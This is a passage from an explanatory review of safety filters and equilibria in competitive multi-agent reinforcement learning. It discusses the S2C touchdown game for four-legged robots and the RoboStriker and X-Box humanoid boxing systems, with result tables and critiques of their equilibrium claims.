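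In the violation total, games under the budget offset games over it, so a long run of safe games can make up for a few very dangerous ones. Low total regret also does not imply low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has no regret by this definition, because every move breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, but an opponent who always plays paper wins every game.

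The assumption that costs have a fixed average is hard to drop. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues showing that when constraints can change adversarially, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violations grow more slowly than the number of games, even against a fixed opponent. In racing, the rival's driving helps determine which manoeuvres end in a collision, so a rival who keeps changing tactics also keeps changing the agent's costs.

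## Forbidden actions and safety filters

A designer who cannot tolerate any violations can block the actions that cause them instead of penalizing those actions. Robots usually do this with a safety filter, which checks each action the policy outputs and replaces it if it would lead to a violation. The filter removes actions from the game rather than changing their payoffs as a penalty does, and this can change the game's equilibrium.

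### Removing moves from a game

When both players in the Rush and Feint game use their equilibrium strategies, the attacker wins 7/15 of games, or about 0.47. The table shows what happens when a rule forbids some moves.

| Forbidden | Attacker's equilibrium play | Defender's equilibrium play | Attacker's winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rush 5/9, Feint 4/9 | Hold 2/3, Lunge 1/3 | 0.47 |
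| Lunge | Rush | Hold | 0.6 |
| Rush | Feint | Hold | 0.3 |
| Rush and Lunge | Feint | Hold | 0.3 |

Lunging is the defender's only good response to a rush, so if the defender cannot lunge, the attacker can rush every time. If the attacker cannot rush, it has to feint, and the defender holds. The defender then has no reason to lunge, so forbidding lunges as well makes no difference.

In a two-player zero-sum game, losing an action never helps a player who plays well, because that player could already choose not to use it. But a rule that restricts both players can still help one of them, as the ban on both moves helps the defender here.

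When both moves are forbidden, always holding is the defender's equilibrium strategy, so its exploitability is zero. This guarantee covers only opponents who obey the rule. An attacker who breaks the rule and rushes wins 60% of games, twice as many as in the restricted game.

This problem remains even if a player who causes an accident loses the game. Suppose the designer forbids rushing because it sometimes ends in a collision, which counts as a loss for the attacker. If the 0.6 already includes those losses, an attacker who is free to rush still wins more often by rushing. A player whose filter rules out every risk may therefore lose to opponents who take risks and usually avoid accidents.

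### Rules about combinations of moves

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. Suppose that rushing and lunging are each harmless alone but cause a collision when one player rushes and the other lunges. If a rule forbids only this combination, each player's allowed actions depend on what the other does. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by switching only its own policy to another that the shared rule allows.

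The example has one such equilibrium, in which the attacker rushes and the defender holds. The defender would gain by lunging, but may not do so while the attacker rushes, so the attacker wins 60% of games. This result depends on how the safety rule is worded. If the rule instead forbade any move that could end in a collision, it would rule out both Rush and Lunge, and the attacker would win only 30% of games.

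Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, give a method for finding these equilibria when a constraint must hold at every step. It isn't enough to check whether the current state breaks the constraint. A car speeding towards a wall has not hit anything yet, but it may already be too late to stop. The method therefore gives each agent two policies:

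1. The agents' safety policies learn together to stay as far from a violation as possible. This identifies a set of states from which they can remain safe indefinitely.
2. Inside that set, an agent may take an action only if the safety policies could still keep everyone safe afterwards.
3. The agents improve their task policies one at a time, in random order. Each picks the allowed action with the highest value, given what the others currently do.

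Taking turns saves computation because ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 joint actions (nearly ten million) but only 50 individual actions. Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions.

The proof does not extend to competitive games because it assumes that all agents share one reward. Under that assumption, each agent's improvement raises the same total, which must eventually stop rising. In a zero-sum game, one player's improvement is the other's loss. Rivals who move at the same time also cannot check that their choices are compatible, and each would prefer the other to give way.

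A stricter rule avoids this problem by requiring a player to stay safe whatever its opponent does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) study zero-sum games in which one player must obey this rule and its adversary may do anything. They prove that their method finds the safe policy with the best worst-case reward, again for games with finitely many states and actions.

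### What a perfect filter does

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues applied the stricter rule to both players in Safety to Competence (S2C), the method they tested in the touchdown game between four-legged robots. In that game, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault for a collision. This also affects tactics, because a robot that stands still in its rival's path is not at fault if the rival runs into it.

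The theory rests on two definitions. A state is safe for a robot if the robot can avoid violations from then on, whatever the opponent does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to another safe state, again whatever the opponent does. A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and for every safe state it satisfies two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

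Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, had proved that such a filter does no harm to a single agent in a fixed environment. The agent can treat the filter as part of the environment, with transition probabilities

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)).

With the filter in place, an agent that starts in a safe state never violates the constraint, even during training. Any learning method that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one, and the best policy it can find there, once filtered, matches the best policy that never violates the constraint. The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never violate the constraint, so an agent willing to risk violations might still earn more reward.

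Perfect filters are hard to build, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations with a simulated car. The first relied on a network's estimate of whether an action was safe, and it allowed some violations. The second simulated the action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed it only if the car could come to rest safely. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Agents trained with either filter did at least as well as agents trained with constrained policy optimisation or with episodes that ended at a violation.

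The simulation worked so well because a parked car stays safe. A robot in a contest cannot stay safe by stopping, since its opponent can come to it. A fast drone also cannot turn in time if it reacts only when danger is close. *MSMAR-RL* (2025), a method for drones in pursuit games, therefore estimates the danger several steps ahead and switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimate is too high.

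### The theorem for two players

Wu and colleagues extend the single-agent result to zero-sum games in which both players have perfect filters. They prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game, with its actions passed through the filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players may use only safe policies. The proof is short:

1. Suppose one player could gain by switching to another safe policy while its opponent carried on as before.
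2. That policy uses only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged.
3. The player could therefore make the same switch in the filtered game and gain the same amount.
4. This is impossible, because no player can gain by switching alone in an equilibrium of the filtered game.

The argument needs both conditions in the definition of a perfect filter. If the filter let unsafe actions through, the players might use unsafe policies. If it blocked safe actions, the second step would fail. For example, suppose every move in the Rush and Feint game is safe, but the defender's filter wrongly blocks lunging. The equilibrium of the filtered game is then Rush against Hold, which gives the attacker 0.6. A defender whose filter allowed lunging could cut this to 0.2, so holding is not an equilibrium policy when all safe policies are allowed.

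The theorem also assumes that the opponent plays safely, and the defender's best move can change if it doesn't. Suppose Rush and Lunge are forbidden again, but the defender has a third move, Retreat, which is safe and lets the attacker win 0.4 of games whether it rushes or feints. If the attacker obeys the rule and feints, the defender should hold, which concedes only 0.3. If the attacker may also rush, holding could concede 0.6, so the defender should retreat. A defender trained with filters on both sides learns to hold. Under the approach of Li, Hu and colleagues, which leaves the adversary unrestricted, it would learn to retreat.

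A filtered robot may have another weakness against opponents without filters. Wu and colleagues define a collision by the distance between the robots, so a perfect filter would avoid every collision, including those that the rules blame on the rival. An unfiltered robot could stand its ground against a charging rival and win if the rival ran into it. A filtered robot would have to move aside, and a rival that discovered this could charge at it to clear a path to the line.

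### Training in two stages

S2C approximates the perfect filter with neural networks, which it trains before the robots learn to compete.

The first stage trains the filter. A robot learns to avoid violations while an adversary tries to cause them, and neither receives a reward for touchdowns. This produces a fallback policy, which does whatever is safest, and a critic, which estimates how safe an action is against the worst-case opponent. The training method converges only to a local solution, so even in theory the filter is not guaranteed to be perfect.

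In the second stage, two robots learn to win touchdowns in a simulator that passes all their actions through the filters. If the critic approves an action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter searches for a similar action that the critic approves, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The task policies receive no description of the filter and no penalty for triggering it, so they learn about it only from the results of their actions.

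In about 35% of the parallel games, a robot faces an opponent from a pool of earlier policies, with preference for those it beats about half the time. AlphaStar's league instead favoured opponents that its main agents tended to lose to. Preferring even matches keeps training stable, but it gives a robot less practice against old opponents that reliably beat it and so reveal its weaknesses.

Li and Azizan warn that training the filter first would work poorly with deep networks, because the safety network learns from one range of situations and the task policy then visits others. S2C's results show that this order can work well in at least one game. But the mismatch may help explain why its robots still committed violations, since a feinting robot probably reaches positions that were rare during the filter's training.

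### Results in the touchdown game

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and winning together: ending the episode at a violation, a fixed penalty, constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian method. They also tested each of these with S2C's filter added after training. They trained each of the nine versions five times and had them all play one another in simulation. The table shows how often each version won and how often it completed a game without a violation. In the symmetric game, both robots race for a line. In the other game, one attacks and one defends.

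| Version | Wins, symmetric | Safe, symmetric | Wins, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending the episode | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Ending the episode, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Fixed penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
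| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

S2C won most often in both games. In the symmetric game, its win rate also varied the least across its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 to 11.4 for the other versions.

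A violation loses the game, but committing fewer violations cannot be the only reason S2C won. In the symmetric game, the Lagrangian policies with the filter added were slightly safer than S2C but won only 44.6% of games.

Adding the filter after training made every baseline safer in the symmetric game and changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, however, the filter lowered the win rate of the policies trained by ending the episode by 22 percentage points and made them no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which repeatedly interrupts their play. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had reported a similar problem with filters added to already trained controllers, and found that a controller performs better if it can learn to account for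 the filter during training.

When Liu and colleagues ran the boxing system X-Box on real robots, they made the controller stand idle whenever it lost track of a robot's position. The A3 robot was idle 49.4% of the time, up from 35.5% in simulation, and its punching time fell from 43.2% to 29.5%.

The comparison does not show how much S2C gains from using the filter during training and how much from using it in matches. Running the trained S2C policies without the filter would help separate these effects. If the policies still won as often, the filter's main benefit would be to make learning easier.

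Wu and colleagues observed that feints and abrupt stop-and-turn moves appeared noticeably earlier in training with S2C than with the baselines. This observation comes from watching the training, and they do not report when each tactic appeared or how often. They suggest that the filter brakes or steadies the robot before it fails, so more of the training can go toward tactics. Similarly, in Pommerman, an agent learned to use bombs only after researchers blocked the moves that led to certain death.

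### How exploitable are the trained robots?

The symmetric game has a value of 0, because neither side has an advantage. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate a policy's exploitability as the largest margin by which any policy in their evaluation pool beats it:

largest value over π′ in the pool of (wins for π′ − wins for π) / games played.

This margin was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the other versions. The strongest opponent therefore won about 55% of games against S2C and between about 77% and 88% against the others.

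The pool contained the policies from the nine versions in the comparison, none of which had trained to beat a finished S2C robot, so 0.11 is a lower bound on S2C's exploitability, and possibly a very loose one. KataGo also did well against opponents that had not trained to beat it.

The measure also favours whichever version is strongest. S2C faces a pool of mostly weaker policies, while every other version faces a pool that includes S2C. Since S2C's average margin over the other versions was 0.53, their scores of 0.54 to 0.75 may mostly reflect the size of their losses to S2C. In that case, the exploitability figures add little information beyond the win rates.

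The pool includes unfiltered policies, so the results show that S2C copes with opponents that sometimes play unsafely, which the theorem does not guarantee. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that S2C is hard to exploit even for reckless opponents. But a policy that is reckless in general is a much weaker test than one that has learned which risks work against S2C.

A better test would be to freeze an S2C robot's policy and train new opponents to beat it, some with the filter and some without. The robot's results against the filtered opponents would indicate how close S2C comes to the equilibrium in the theorem, and its results against the unfiltered ones would show how much a robot loses by playing safely when its rival does not.

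The theorem gives no estimate of how far an imperfect filter or an imperfectly trained policy moves the result from an equilibrium, and Wu and colleagues leave that question open. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation in games that started from a safe position, but S2C's robots completed only 90% of their symmetric games without a violation.

### Ten trials against a person

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack-and-defence game on a real robot with a human opponent. Each of the five methods played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The baselines ran without the added filter. An attack succeeded if the robot reached the line, and a defence succeeded if time ran out first.

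| Method | Successful attacks | Safe attacks | Successful defences | Safe defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Ending the episode | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The robot trained with constrained policy optimisation committed no violations as defender, but it never stopped the human attacker. It moved passively across the field and did not challenge the person at close range. It would have been the best defender if judged by safety alone. The same policy committed a violation in every round as attacker, so it had not learned to be cautious in general.

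S2C succeeded in 14 of 20 rounds, compared with 11 for the robot trained by ending episodes. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the trials show that S2C works on a real robot but not that it is better than this baseline. Its lead over the other three methods is much clearer.

The person's peak speed while defending was also higher against S2C, averaging 2.14 metres per second compared with 0.74 against the Lagrangian robot. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that S2C faced more demanding play. That is plausible, but an opponent also has less time and less reason to run when the robot fails early.

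### Boxing with movements learned from people

A designer can also restrict actions without a filter, by giving the policy a set of commands that produce only certain movements. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for boxing between G1 humanoid robots, each with 29 powered joints. They recorded professional boxers, added mirrored copies to get about half an hour of movement, and trained a network to reproduce it on the robot. They then compressed these skills into a code of 32 numbers. A second network, the decoder, turns a code and the robot's current posture into targets for the joints.

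The boxing policy chooses only the code, so it cannot command a movement that the decoder would never produce. It trained first against a stationary opponent and then through neural fictitious self-play, with an added reward for moving like the recorded boxers. The robot can still fall, so the decoder does not guarantee safety as a perfect filter would.

Yin and colleagues measured engagement, the share of time a robot spent facing its opponent from 0.5 to 1.2 metres away. They also measured how many of its attempted punches landed with enough force. All versions fought the same opponent.

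| Version | Engagement | Punches landed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the joints | 0.315 | 0.142 |
| Direct control, with the style reward | 0.465 | 0.285 |
| Learned movements, without the style reward | 0.720 | 0.490 |
| Learned movements, with the style reward (RoboStriker) | 0.824 | 0.685 |

The style reward helped in both cases, but limiting the movements made a larger difference. Some of that difference probably comes from the training method, because the versions with direct control used ordinary self-play. A version with the learned movements that always trained against the latest opponent had an engagement of 0.580, closer to the 0.465 for direct control with the style reward.

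Removing actions cannot help a player who already plays well, so the limit must have helped by making good play easier to learn. Most combinations of joint positions make a humanoid fall, and a robot that keeps falling gets little practice at boxing. Policies with codes of 8 and 16 numbers won only 7.1% and 23.6% of bouts against the standard version, which uses 32, because short codes reproduced the recorded movements poorly. A code of 64 numbers reproduced them slightly better than the standard code, but its policy won only 39.2%, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the larger space it had to search.

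However, limiting the movements was not enough to produce boxing. A policy that had the learned movements but no practice against a stationary opponent had an engagement of only 0.120, lower than with direct control. It still won 94% of its bouts against the direct-control version without the style reward. A bout ended when any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground, so a robot could win by staying upright while its opponent fell.

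### What RoboStriker's approximate equilibrium means

An earlier version of the paper, by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), states that the training converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The claim rests on three assumptions:

- The possible codes form a closed and bounded set. This holds because the system scales every code to lie on a sphere.
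- The payoffs are bounded and mathematically well behaved.
- Each training update produces an approximate best response to the opponent's past play, with a bounded error.

The third assumption includes most of what needs to be proved, since reinforcement learning may fail to find a good response. The paper also gives no value for ε. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, every pair of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2, so the claim means little without a number. The second assumption also has a gap, because the existence theorem the paper cites requires continuous payoffs, while the paper assumes only that they are bounded and measurable. In boxing, a tiny change in movement can decide whether a robot falls, so the payoffs may not be continuous.

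Even an exact equilibrium would cover only opponents that use the same decoder. The later version of the paper acknowledges this by describing an approximate equilibrium over the movements that the decoder can produce. Like the defender who holds when rushing is forbidden, RoboStriker has no guarantee against an opponent that can make other moves.

X-Box was such an opponent. It has its own commands and its own network for carrying them out, and it won nearly all its bouts against RoboStriker. When both systems controlled a G1, the robot RoboStriker had trained on, RoboStriker lost all 1,024 bouts, falling in 95.9% of them and leaving the arena in the rest. The result is therefore not explained by the many other bouts that put RoboStriker in bodies it had not trained with.

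X-Box could make movements that RoboStriker's decoder could not, so these defeats do not contradict the equilibrium claim. They also do not show that X-Box found a tactical weakness, since RoboStriker may have had poor balance under the new conditions. Testing RoboStriker against an idle X-Box robot would help distinguish these explanations, as motionless opponents did in the experiments on adversarial policies. If RoboStriker fell just as often, the problem would be its control of its body rather than its choice of punches.

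X-Box's equilibrium has the same limitation, because its policies trained only against opponents that used the same 17 commands. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed commands limit how varied X-Box's movements can be. X-Box must finish each movement before it starts another, so a boxer that could stop a punch halfway would be outside the game it trained on.
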